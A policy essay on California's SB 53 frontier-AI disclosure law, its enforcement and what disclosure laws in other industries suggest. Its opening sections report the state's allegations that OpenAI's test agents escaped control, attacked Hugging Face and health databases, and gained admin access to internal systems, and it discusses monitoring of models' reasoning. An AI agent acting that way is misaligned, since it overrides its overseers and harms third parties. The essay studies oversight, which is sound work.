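In February the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the office opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed suit on November 16. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring.

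In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleged that the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. It also alleged that OpenAI and others had since found similar attacks by OpenAI's agents, including one on foreign government databases of health information and one in which agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own critical systems. The company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

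That figure is probably the most useful single piece of evidence about loss of control to come out in 2026, and the state got it through an investigation rather than a routine disclosure. The complaint's cover page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not the penalty section of SB 53, although the state accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies.

A legislator would struggle to turn the number into a rule because it could cover anything from an agent that briefly opened a forbidden web page to one that stole health records, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tests the company ran. There is no comparable figure for Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, so the number doesn't show whether OpenAI is unusually careless or merely the company that the state investigated. The attorney general says his subpoenas produced only some public information,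 company blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages that described selected incidents in general terms. This is one side's account in a lawsuit, and a company under investigation has legal reasons to answer narrowly. But the account suggests that an office without an open investigation will find it hard to learn more.

The state will begin publishing its own reports in 2027, starting with the first annual incident report from the Office of Emergency Services. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the attorney general must also start publishing an annual report. The incident figures will probably leave out most escapes that injured nobody, because few of those meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. A count of zero might mean that companies were careful, were lucky, or did not report their incidents.

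In the Carnegie Endowment's November report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by generating information for later policies. They want California to ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents, to build its capacity to evaluate models, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also expect early decisions, such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials sort incident reports, to shape the state's approach for years.

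They say that SB 53's approach lets government bodies verify what companies claim. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that the law offers no systematic way to do so, and predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Events in 2026 fit that prediction better. A watchdog and several journalists compared public documents, and the state began investigating OpenAI after an attack the victim discovered.

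### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline for SB 53, since scoring finished before October 2025, about three months before the law came into force. It is the latest edition of an index, published by researchers at Stanford and other universities, that scores developers of general-purpose models out of 100. The indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, the model's properties and risks, and how people use it.

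| Edition | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 |
| 2024 | 58 |
| 2025 | about 41 |

All eight developers that appeared in both of the first two editions scored higher in 2024, although OpenAI gained only one point. Most of that progress had disappeared by 2025. The comparison is rough because the researchers changed some indicators and the list of companies between editions. Still, the average score gives little reason to expect that companies will keep becoming more open without being forced to.

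The largest AI companies clustered in the middle of the 2025 ranking. At the bottom, xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, noted that these two companies disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they did to reduce those risks. It concluded that transparency depended mainly on how much each company prioritized it, and that the industry as a whole faced no strong incentive either way.

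Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were an exception to the general secrecy. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that four such companies averaged around five times as many points on questions about data, computing power and other inputs as the nine that sold partly or wholly to consumers. A likely reason is that business customers, such as banks and hospitals, can demand documents before signing a contract, while individual consumers cannot. The group has only four companies, though, so other explanations are possible.

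The Index measures whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is accurate or the model is safe. It also covers subjects that SB 53 doesn't, such as environmental impact. A legislator could use it to see which subjects companies avoid, but not to decide which safeguards to require. The 2025 scores came too early to test SB 53's effect. But xAI, which the researchers judged to have disclosed nothing about risks, was among the five companies with fuller frameworks by July 2026. California's law and approaching European deadlines may have prompted that change when a low score had not.

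### What an outside evaluator could ask

Independent evaluators might fill some of the gaps, but they have depended on the companies' cooperation. METR, a nonprofit Ball had named as an early example of private oversight, spent months preparing a Frontier Risk Report on the danger that companies will lose control of their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. One of the people who ran the project described it in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

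METR had to work out what it wanted to argue about the risk, then write questions that each had an obvious connection to that argument. For example, it asked whether models reasoned in an internal code instead of English, and all four companies said theirs did not. It could not ask a company for a detailed description of its training process, though the answer might have raised questions nobody had thought of. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

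The evaluator's contacts at each company sent the answers to lawyers and communications staff, who reviewed them and produced what she called a "Very Official Response". The companies could also redact whatever they liked. For months, only a few people at METR could see everything that went into the report. In one exercise, a single METR employee worked alone for three weeks and had to avoid revealing anything in meetings with his own manager. When the evaluators could talk to other experts, those experts raised considerations METR had missed.

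The lost conversations matter as much as the redactions, because an evaluator who can't discuss a strange result with a specialist may misread it and publish the mistake. A METR employee wrote the post and would benefit if companies gave evaluators more access, but she praised her contacts at the companies and did not accuse them of hiding anything in particular.

Companies do sometimes volunteer awkward facts. The same post mentions that several had reported accidentally training on their models' written reasoning. Developers try to limit how much training shapes that reasoning, because if a model learns to write what its trainers like to see, its reasoning may no longer show what it is going to do. Such an accident hurts nobody directly and is not in itself a critical safety incident under SB 53, but a legislator would need to know about it to decide whether to rely on monitoring models'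 reasoning as a safeguard.

### The cost of reporting

Casper and colleagues point out that companies publish selectively. A company has a financial reason to withhold evidence that it expects to lead to costly rules. Suppose a binding safety rule would cost a developer $500 million, and reporting an alarming test result would raise the chance of that rule by 1 percentage point. Reporting the result would then cost the company an expected $5 million (0.01 × $500 million). California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.15 limits the penalty for concealment to $1 million per violation. Even if the attorney general caught every violation, a company that cared only about money would hide the result, saving an expected $4 million.

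More generally, let Δp be the increase in the chance of a rule, C the rule's cost to the company, c the chance that someone exposes the concealment, and K everything the company would lose if that happened. Reporting is cheaper only when

cK > ΔpC.

With ΔpC fixed at $5 million, the result depends heavily on what K includes:

| What exposure costs the company | Total (K) | Chance of exposure (c) needed for reporting to be cheaper |
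|---|---|---|
| One $1 million fine | $1 million | cannot be cheaper |
| One $10 million fine, the maximum in an earlier version of SB 53 | $10 million | above 50% |
| A $1 million fine and $19 million in lost business | $20 million | above 25% |
| A $1 million fine and a scandal that raises the chance of the rule by 10 points | $51 million | above about 10% |

The regulation a company fears may also be its best reason to be honest. A cover-up can alarm legislators more than the original result would have, so a company that expects someone to find out should report early. That reason is weaker if legislators have already shown that they won't regulate, though the company then also risks less by reporting.

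The fine is per violation, so a company that hid the same result from six required documents could be fined $6 million if a court counted each document as a separate violation. There is no fine for staying silent about something like the Hugging Face attack, which SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report.

A company can also avoid finding the evidence. Suppose a test has a 30 percent chance of producing the alarming result, and reporting that result would cost the company $5 million. If the company would report it honestly, running the test adds $1.5 million to its expected costs, on top of the cost of the test itself. Skipping the test is legal unless the law or the company's own framework requires the test. SB 1047 would have made developers keep detailed records of their tests, but SB 53 has no such requirement. If staff discuss a worrying result but never write it down, a subpoena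 would uncover little.

Openness can bring legal trouble too. California's suit relies partly on OpenAI's public assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. The state is right to punish false assurances, but a cautious lawyer might respond by making the next framework vaguer. Companies also have commercial secrets to protect. xAI sued over another California law, AB 2013, which requires a high-level summary of the data used to train a model. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the company argues that its training data is a trade secret and that forced disclosure takes its property without compensation. A competitor could learn something from a detailed list of datasets, but the law does not say how detailed the summary must be, so it may not force a company to reveal much.

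In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the state to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve their security. This complicates the view that companies hide evidence to avoid rules. OpenAI said similar measures of its own had already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary.

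In the example, suppose the rule costs OpenAI $500 million but wins it $600 million in business from competitors that cannot afford to comply. Raising the chance of the rule by one percentage point is then worth $1 million to the company, which gives it a reason to publicize the alarming result. Kimura's worry depends on which companies the rule covers, and SB 53's main duties do not apply to small ones. But legislators should expect companies to share evidence more freely for rules they can already meet than for rules that would hurt them, so the record may be misleading even if it looks complete.

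### What could offset the incentive

Reputation works best when someone with power over the company pays attention. The high scores of companies that sell to businesses suggest that business customers can have that power. Ordinary users mostly can't judge a risk assessment, and many of them would have to cancel their subscriptions for a company to lose $19 million in business, as in the table's third row.

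Confidentiality lowers a company's expected cost of reporting truthfully. If a report that only a few officials see raises the chance of the rule by 0.1 percentage points, its expected cost to the company is $500,000. With a $1 million fine for withholding, reporting is cheaper than withholding whenever the chance of exposure is above 50 percent. But the report costs less largely because it is less likely to lead to a rule. In California, the emergency office reads the details and legislators later get anonymous totals, which may make the reports more candid but also mean they are used less. Letting a few legislators read the full reports in private would reduce this problem but add some risk of leaks.

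Outside audits can keep a company from benefiting when it doesn't look for problems, but only if the auditor chooses the tests. METR could not ask open-ended questions, and SB 53 requires developers only to say how much they used outside evaluators. In November 2026, state officials recommended requiring independent testing at every stage from training to release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract may also prefer not to find anything alarming.

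Researchers without a contract with an AI company can test the models the public can buy. If their tests break the company's terms of use, they could lose their accounts or be sued. The safe harbor that Bommasani and colleagues recommended would protect them at almost no cost to the state. But they would still be testing models with safeguards on, usually after release, so they could not have examined the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face.

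### Whether SB 53 protects too few whistleblowers

An employee can expose results that a company hides from everyone else. In the example, whistleblowers make exposure more likely, but even certain exposure would not persuade the company to disclose if it would lose only $1 million. Whistleblowers affect its decision mainly by causing a scandal or an investigation. They also have to know about the result and believe they can safely report it.

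SB 53's whistleblower section covers safety staff, although Winshell's article on the law called its protection an illusion. If an engineer on the water utility developer's safety team knew that her managers had hidden the failed Spanish tests, she could go to the attorney general, and the company could not use a gag clause to stop her.

The section also has strengths that make "illusion" too strong a word for what it offers safety staff. According to the law firm Kilpatrick (2025), the company must brief its officers or directors on internal reports every quarter, leaving out any who are accused of wrongdoing. Directors would then find it harder to claim that nobody had told them. If a court orders the company to stop retaliating, an appeal does not suspend the order.

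The protection is much weaker for other people who might see the evidence. California alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. A network engineer might notice those signs before anyone on a safety team. If her job doesn't include managing catastrophic risk, SB 53's whistleblower section probably doesn't cover her. California's general whistleblower law would help her less if she reported only that the agents could escape the test environment. A contractor hired to attack the model would be worse off, because the legislature removed contractors from the bill.

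Even covered employees get limited help after retaliation. According to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2025), whistleblowers who sue under SB 53 can obtain only court orders and attorneys' fees. A court might order the company to give an engineer her job back, but SB 53 would not compensate her for months of lost pay or for shares she had to give up. Kokotajlo risked shares worth millions of dollars to keep his freedom to speak, and few employees would do the same.

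The state's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned publicly of "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress would lead to a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. A general warning like this reveals no test results and is safer to give than an account of a particular failure, but it is much less useful to someone drafting a rule.

Extending the section to every employee and contractor, and letting them recover lost pay, would fix most of these problems. It would also bring in more mistaken reports, and companies might share even less with their own staff, which Labenz and Ball suspected was already happening. But the present definition depends on an employee's responsibilities, which the company decides, and officials could not fix that by reading reports more carefully. A developer that keeps its safety team small and tells it little also limits how many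 people can safely report what they know.

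## When disclosure led to binding rules in other industries

California's disclosure law is too new to show whether evidence about AI will lead to binding safety rules, but older disclosure laws have had decades to produce results. In the United States, manufacturers must report the toxic chemicals they release, food companies must list trans fat on their labels, chemical makers must share safety data with the government, and cigarette companies must print a health warning. Stricter laws eventually followed in all four cases.

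| Disclosure law | What followed | Years between |
|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory, 1986 | Clean Air Act amendments on toxic air pollution, 1990 | 4 |
| Trans-fat labeling rule, 2003 | Order removing the main source of artificial trans fat from food, 2015 | 12 |
| Toxic Substances Control Act, 1976 | Stronger powers to test and restrict chemicals, 2016 | 40 |
| Cigarette labeling law, 1965 | Ban on radio and television advertising, 1970 | 5 |
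| Cigarette labeling law, 1965 | Federal regulation of the product itself, 2009 | 44 |

The dates alone don't show that disclosure caused the later law. Whether it did depends on who used the information and what else was pushing the government to act.

### Toxic releases and the Clean Air Act

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and a later chemical release in West Virginia drew attention to the danger in the United States. Congress responded in 1986 with a law on chemical emergencies and the public's right to know about them, according to Reitze's *Control of Hazardous Air Pollution*. At the last minute, its sponsors added a requirement that manufacturers report each plant's annual releases of each listed chemical. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to publish the reports in a database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Graham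 and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, found that neither the agency nor most environmental groups took much interest, because publishing numbers seemed weaker than limiting pollution.

In 1985, Representative Henry Waxman of California estimated that 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals went into the air each year, and he recalled that industry denounced the figure as paranoia. The first inventory, published in 1989, put the total at 2.7 billion pounds, about 34 times his estimate.

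The EPA already had the power to limit these pollutants, since the Clean Air Act had required it from 1970 to set standards that protected public health with an "ample margin of safety". In twenty years it had regulated some sources of only seven pollutants. Congress rewrote that part of the act in November 1990, naming 189 pollutants and giving the EPA ten years to set standards for all the industries that emitted large amounts of them. The agency issued the first standard, for dry cleaners, in September 1993, according to EPA press releases. By then it was ten months past its deadline for the first forty industries. Existing plants could get up to three more years to comply, so a decade could pass between the disclosure law and a limit on a plant's emissions.

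The inventory seems to have helped build support for regulation. Garrett and Winner (1992), in *Regulation of Hazardous Emissions*, explain that many observers had thought toxic emissions mainly affected workers, whom another agency already protected. The inventory revealed how much pollution there was nationwide, and public pressure for regulation grew. Graham and Miller also think the early figures increased support for the 1990 amendments.

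However, Waxman was raising the issue before any company had to report, so the inventory did not start the campaign for a new law. President George H. W. Bush announced his clean air proposals in June 1989. The resulting bill also covered smog, vehicle exhaust and acid rain, so Congress had plenty of other reasons to pass it.

The EPA also moved slowly for a legal reason. Some environmental groups thought an "ample margin of safety" meant zero emissions of cancer-causing chemicals, a standard that would have closed major industries. EPA's *Air toxics* attributes the delay to disputes over the safety margin, health effects and exposure, and concludes that the lack of progress helped persuade Congress to try another approach.

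Under the new approach, an existing plant had to do at least as well as the average of the cleanest 12 percent of plants in its category, and a new plant had to match the best. The EPA would then check what risk remained and decide whether to go further. Congress could therefore act without knowing how many people the pollution was killing. That number could not be read from the inventory, which counted pounds of chemicals without adjusting for their toxicity or how many people breathed them. EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* gives one estimate of 300 to 1,500 cancer deaths a year and another of 1,000 to 3,000.

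Publicity also affected companies directly. Reported releases fell by 46 percent between 1988 and 1999, mostly in the first five years. Graham and Miller explain that executives wanted to get off the published lists of top polluters by the next edition, so they began with quick changes such as new cleaning procedures. But one study of the waste that companies reported between 1991 and 1994 found that half of the reductions came from changes in how they counted it. The 1990 amendments also encouraged companies to cut air releases, so publicity was not the only cause of the decline.

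### Trans fat

Most artificial trans fat came from partially hydrogenated oils, which food companies used in products such as cakes and frostings. Studies in the early 1990s linked artificial trans fat to heart disease. In 1994, the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a campaign group, asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to require nutrition labels to list trans fat, according to CSPI's *Peter's Memo*. The FDA proposed the rule in 1999 and adopted it in 2003, and it took effect in January 2006.

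Shoppers could now compare the trans fat in two brands of cookies, and companies changed their recipes. The FDA's estimate of average trans-fat intake from partially hydrogenated oils fell from 4.6 grams a day in 2003 to 1.0 gram in 2012, according to its 2015 order in the Federal Register. Like the polluters, the companies moved quickly at first. A market analysis cited in *Potential of trans fats policies to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in mortality* found that the average trans-fat content of processed foods fell by 30 percent from 2007 to 2008 and by 49 percent from 2007 to 2011.

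Blood tests also suggest that trans-fat intake fell. Restrepo (2020), in *Intake of trans-fats among US youth declined from 1999–2000 to 2009–2010*, found that trans-fat levels in the blood of American children and adolescents fell by about 62 percent over the decade. But a type that occurs naturally in meat and dairy fell almost as much as a type common in hydrogenated oils, so the labels may not explain the whole decline.

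Other governments also imposed limits, including Denmark, which restricted artificial trans fat in 2003. New York City barred restaurants from frying with most partially hydrogenated oils in July 2007 and extended the limit to all their food a year later, according to NYC Food Policy Center's *Three Years After FDA Released Its Determination*. In *The Demise of Artificial Trans Fat*, Wootan, Amico and colleagues (2021) attribute the decline to state and local laws, voluntary changes by companies, lawsuits, research and advocacy. They drew partly on their own files from the campaign, so they had inside knowledge but also some motive to think that campaigning mattered.

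In June 2015 the FDA ordered companies to stop using partially hydrogenated oils unless it approved a particular use. The order gave them three years, and the FDA later extended the final deadline to January 2021. The agency relied on experiments in which volunteers ate controlled diets and on studies that followed people for years. A combined analysis of nearly 140,000 people found that getting an extra 2 percent of calories from trans fat instead of carbohydrates raised the risk of heart disease by 23 percent. The FDA wrote that it did not base the decision on its estimates of how much trans fat people ate.

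Labeling probably also made the ban easier because companies had responded by changing many recipes, which showed that they could do without much of the oil. The FDA estimated that removing the rest would cost $6.2 billion over twenty years and bring benefits of $140 billion, although it thought the benefits could be as low as $11 billion.

The success of labeling also gave opponents an argument against the ban. Some commenters on the FDA's proposal doubted that cutting the small remaining amount would improve public health. Others wanted better labels or voluntary reductions instead. The FDA answered that even a small drop in risk would prevent many heart attacks across the population, and that labeling was not the best way to deal with an ingredient that experts no longer accepted as safe. If the agency had agreed with these critics, it could easily have stopped at disclosure.

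The FDA could act without a new law from Congress because companies could use the oils without approval only while qualified experts generally recognized them as safe. New information could reopen that question at any time, so the loss of consensus was in effect a trigger for regulation. Even so, the order came eleven years after the Center for Science in the Public Interest petitioned for one. In one set of estimates, the FDA found that removing the remaining trans fat would prevent between 490 and 22,770 deaths from heart disease a year, depending on the method and the replacement fat. The delay allowed harm to continue, but the harm came gradually, and a later ban could still prevent most future harm.

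### Chemicals and the burden of proof

In 1976 Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act to help the EPA gather evidence on industrial chemicals and restrict those that posed an unreasonable risk. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the agency began its reviews in 1979. John Stephenson of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates how well federal programs work, testified in *Chemical Regulation* (2009) that the EPA had so far required tests on only about 200 chemicals and restricted five.

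Companies had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical and hand over any test data they had. They also had to report information suggesting that a chemical posed a substantial risk. But the act did not generally require them to test their chemicals. Stephenson told Congress that 85 percent of the notices for new chemicals contained no health or safety data. Companies had reasons not to test, since some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a company that found a serious danger would have to report it.

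To order tests on an existing chemical, the EPA had to show that the available data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment might be heavily exposed. The environmental group EDF called this a "Catch-22" because the agency often needed evidence before it could demand evidence. The exposure option eased this problem, but the process was still slow. GAO's 2013 testimony *Chemical Regulation* reported that a testing rule could take three to five years to finish and that companies then needed another two to two and a half years to do the testing.

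Outsiders could not do much with the information the EPA did receive. About 95 percent of notices for new chemicals included information the company claimed was confidential, and the agency rarely challenged these claims. State officials wanted some of the hidden information to warn emergency crews about toxic substances at factories.

Good evidence of harm did not guarantee a rule either. The EPA knew that asbestos caused cancer and spent ten years preparing a rule to phase out nearly all products that contained it. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the rule because the agency had not supported it with "substantial evidence". The court did not dispute that asbestos was harmful, but to restrict a chemical the EPA also had to justify its choice of restriction, which it believed required extensive analysis of costs and benefits. After losing the case, the EPA completed no further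 bans or limits under that part of the act in the period Stephenson reviewed.

In June 2016, Congress reformed the system with the *Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act*. The EPA no longer has to show that a chemical may be dangerous before ordering tests it needs to evaluate the chemical's risk. It must still show this when it uses another way of requiring tests, set out in EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 4*.

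Most of the evidence that contributed to this reform showed that the existing law was failing. The GAO had documented the problem for years before Congress acted. *TSCA Chemical Safety* (Bergeson and Engler, 2026) also points to new European chemical programs and laws in American states. Europe had begun requiring companies to supply safety data in 2007, so Congress could see that another approach was possible. Arguments over the law have continued since the reform. Engler told a Senate committee on behalf of an industry coalition that unclear wording about risk was still causing trouble in reviews of new chemicals (*Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D*, 2026).

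### Cigarette warnings

The government already had strong evidence about cigarettes when Congress required a warning label. After reviewing more than 7,000 medical articles, the Surgeon General's advisers linked smoking to lung cancer in January 1964. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a warning that smoking was dangerous and contributed substantially to deaths. The tobacco industry preferred to deal with Congress, where it expected more protection, according to the historian Sarah Milov in Friedman (2025), *When Cigarette Warning Labels Led to a Crackdown on Smoking*.

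In July 1965 Congress required cigarette packs to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". It prohibited any other health warning on packs and barred the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements through June 1969, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FTC and the health department also had to send Congress annual reports on smoking, cigarette advertising and the effectiveness of labels. These reports gave Congress a way to learn whether the weak warning worked while stronger ones were temporarily banned.

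The information was meant for smokers, but its immediate effect, if any, is hard to see. In Gallup's surveys, 41 percent of American adults smoked in 1944, and the share did not fall below 40 percent until the late 1970s. The historian Allan Brandt told Friedman that the early rules were "very weak", but credited them with leading to an aggressive grassroots movement against smoking. The label also had advantages for cigarette companies, because a smoker who had seen a warning might find it harder to sue.

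As the temporary ban ran out, Congress passed the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act, which strengthened the warning and ended cigarette advertising on radio and television. The deadline had forced Congress to revisit the subject. The industry also had a reason to accept the advertising ban. Since 1967, stations that ran cigarette commercials had to air messages against smoking, and ending the commercials would end that obligation. By 1969 an industry leader was saying that tobacco companies would agree to stop broadcast advertising, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969*.

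Rules on the cigarettes themselves took much longer. CDC's *Legislation* lists several safety laws from which Congress excluded tobacco, including the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 and the Toxic Substances Control Act. Congress also excluded tobacco from the law on hazardous substances in 1976, after a public health group asked regulators to limit the tar in cigarettes.

When the FDA later tried to regulate tobacco, the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that it had no authority to do so. According to FindLaw, one reason was that the FDA could allow only safe and effective products to stay on the market, a standard cigarettes could hardly meet. Another was that Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965. The labeling law thus became part of the legal case against regulating tobacco. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report.

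### Why some disclosures work better than others

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared many kinds of disclosure law in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*. They found that information changes behavior when people can easily use it in decisions they already make, and when companies notice and respond. One of their examples is the hygiene grade that restaurants in Los Angeles display, which customers can use to compare restaurants without knowing anything about food safety.

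Trans-fat labels worked in much the same way, since the number appeared on the package in a standard format. The toxics inventory was harder for ordinary people to use, but journalists and campaigners could turn it into rankings. Graham and Miller credit its standard forms, regular schedule and separate figures for each plant. SB 53 lets frontier developers choose their own tests and thresholds, so they are harder to rank than polluters or food brands. A model that reportedly failed one company's cybersecurity test may still be safer than a model that passed a different test at another company.

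Fung, Graham and Weil were mainly interested in whether disclosure makes companies behave better. Companies can improve without a new rule, and their improvement can make a rule seem less necessary, as some companies argued about trans fat.

Cary Coglianese, Richard Zeckhauser and Edward Parson looked at the problem from the regulator's side in *Seeking Truth for Power* (2004). Regulators need information to write good rules, but the companies they regulate often have the best information and may withhold it if it would lead to costly restrictions. Regulators therefore have to consider why a company would tell them the truth. The old chemicals law handled this badly, because a company could reduce what it had to report by testing less.

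Trans fat was easier to study than an unreleased AI model because scientists did not need secrets from food companies. They could feed it to volunteers and measure its effect on their cholesterol. Nobody outside an AI company can run experiments on an unreleased model without the developer's help.

### What the four histories can tell us about AI

Disclosure alone did not produce a binding rule in any of these cases. The toxics inventory strengthened the case for a clean air bill that was already moving through Congress. The FDA had independent research and already had the power to act on it. Chemical reform came after decades of criticism and competition from other governments' rules, and Congress banned cigarette advertising when a deadline forced it to act. The delays were longest where the law demanded too much proof or kept regulators out.

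Four cases can't show how often disclosure leads to rules, partly because disclosure laws that led nowhere are easier to forget. Whether a case counts as a success also depends on which rule someone wanted. Someone who wanted limits on cigarette advertising could call the 1965 law a success after five years, but someone who wanted the government to regulate cigarettes themselves would still have called it a failure in 2008.

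Even if we ignore these problems and treat the four cases as a random sample, with two counted as successes, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 percent to 93 percent. In the earlier worked example, where a tenth of the harm came before a later rule, learning first was better than acting now only if the government had more than a 40 percent chance of acting on the evidence. The interval is too wide to show whether the chance for AI is above 40 percent.

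AI also changes much faster than the products in these histories. Trans fat was the same substance in 2015 as in 1994, so old studies remained useful and new ones added to them. Frontier AI developers often replace their leading models within months. If a regulator needed five to seven and a half years to require a test and get the results, as the EPA did under the old chemicals law, the model it wanted to test would be long out of date. Evidence about how a company tests and secures its models might stay useful longer than evidence about one model's abilities.

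The small number of companies makes AI easier to regulate in some ways. More than 22,000 facilities reported to the toxics inventory in 1988, according to EPA's *Expansion of the Toxics Release Inventory Program*, while officials could plausibly visit every American frontier developer in a month. But the small number makes comparison harder. For an industry with fewer than 30 pollution sources, the 1990 amendments required existing sources to match at least the average of the best five. The United States has about five frontier developers, so the same formula would use the average of the whole industry. If all five had poor security, the standard would be poor too. The stricter formula for new plants would work better, since every new model would have to match the best safeguards any developer used.

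The most serious AI harms may have no precedent. Researchers could count heart attacks among people who ate trans fat, and doctors had been treating lung cancer for decades before the cigarette warning. But AI escaping human control has never caused a catastrophe, so researchers have no past cases to count. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want policymakers to use simulations, adversarial testing and experience from other fields as well as observed harms. The air pollution law is somewhat encouraging, because Congress did not need a precise death toll before it required companies to adopt methods that already worked. But Congress did know that the pollution existed and that some plants could control it. Developers may not know which safeguards will work for a kind of AI system that nobody has built yet, and if a government waits for a disaster to find out, the harm may be irreversible.

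## How the wording of a disclosure law can block or prompt later rules

When Congress required a health warning on cigarettes in 1965, it also temporarily barred regulators from demanding more, and the end of that bar forced Congress to take up the subject again. People drafting AI disclosure laws face similar choices. Laws that require the same companies to publish the same test results can still differ in whether they allow states to act on those results.

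### How a disclosure law becomes a ceiling

Congress can stop states from going beyond a federal disclosure law by including a clause that expressly preempts state rules. In 2025 it considered preempting state AI laws through a moratorium with almost no federal duties attached. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that the moratorium would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". The Senate rejected the ten-year moratorium 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

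After that defeat, several supporters of preemption offered disclosure rules in exchange for it. A draft executive order leaked in November 2025, quoted in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, asked the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission and the White House's AI adviser to consider a national AI disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The draft also criticized SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophe. Such a standard could have displaced California's disclosure law without a vote in Congress, if the courts had allowed it.

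A political bargain can have a similar effect after the preemption clause has expired, or if there never was one. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill, and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed in 2026. According to Bullock, Obernolte accepted real duties for AI companies, and Trahan accepted broad preemption in return. If Congress passed such a deal in 2027, and test results in 2028 showed that the country needed a rule on releasing models, supporters of the rule would face the same opponents after already conceding preemption, which those opponents wanted most.

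Companies also build systems to comply with a disclosure law, which gives them a reason to defend that law against a different one. Once a developer's lawyers have written a framework and set a reporting schedule for California, a New York law with the same requirements adds little work, while one with different requirements adds more. New York's legislature removed the RAISE Act's ban on releasing dangerous models when it rewrote the act to match California's SB 53, so this pressure can work against a binding safety rule as well as against duplicate paperwork.

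Legislators may also treat the problem as solved after passing a disclosure law. This is hard to measure because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to write. Some politicians see that more is needed, including Newsom, who has said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). But a member of Congress who has voted for national disclosure, audits and fines could fairly tell voters that she has regulated AI.

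### Clauses that make later rules easier

The simplest way to protect later rules is to make a federal disclosure law a floor, so that states can add stricter requirements. A sunset clause instead changes who has to persuade the legislature. Companies that dislike a disclosure duty can wait it out if it expires after three years, but they need a new vote to keep a ban on state rules that is about to expire. Even if the ban does expire, no one is required to replace it with a safety rule.

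A compulsory review requires officials to look at the evidence on a set date. It works better if the statute also specifies the question they must answer and lets somebody sue when they miss the deadline, as with the air quality standards. Officials can thoroughly review whether a law covers the right companies without ever considering whether those companies need binding rules.

Legislators can also let an agency add rules by itself, which matters because a leading AI model may stay ahead for only months. But the agency can make only the kinds of rules the law authorizes, so one that can prescribe the format of a safety report may not be able to require a safeguard that the report shows is missing.

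With an automatic threshold, legislators agree on the response before they know whether they will need it. For example, a statute could bar the release of any model that breaks into a replica of a utility in more than half of its attempts, until an independent evaluator confirms that safeguards prevent such break-ins. In the earlier worked example, this would make government action on that danger almost certain, but it would not cover dangers the drafters had not imagined. The drafters would also need to choose who runs the test, because a company testing its own model could stop when the result reached 49 percent, just below the threshold.

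Most thresholds in AI disclosure laws only trigger more disclosure. SB 53, for example, automatically requires more disclosure from a developer when its revenue passes $500 million, but no test result under the law automatically creates a new rule on conduct.

### SB 53 in Sacramento and in Washington

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review key definitions every year and recommend updates, including to the definition of which developers the law covers. This should help if a small company builds a dangerous model without reaching the revenue threshold. But the department does not have to say whether disclosure has been enough, and the legislature does not have to vote on its advice.

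ARI argued in November 2025 that this arrangement was tolerable in California but would be inadequate in a federal law. California's legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year and can probably revisit the subject. Congress can take years to update a law even when members agree it needs changing. Text that could be a first step in California could therefore become a nearly permanent limit if Congress enacted it.

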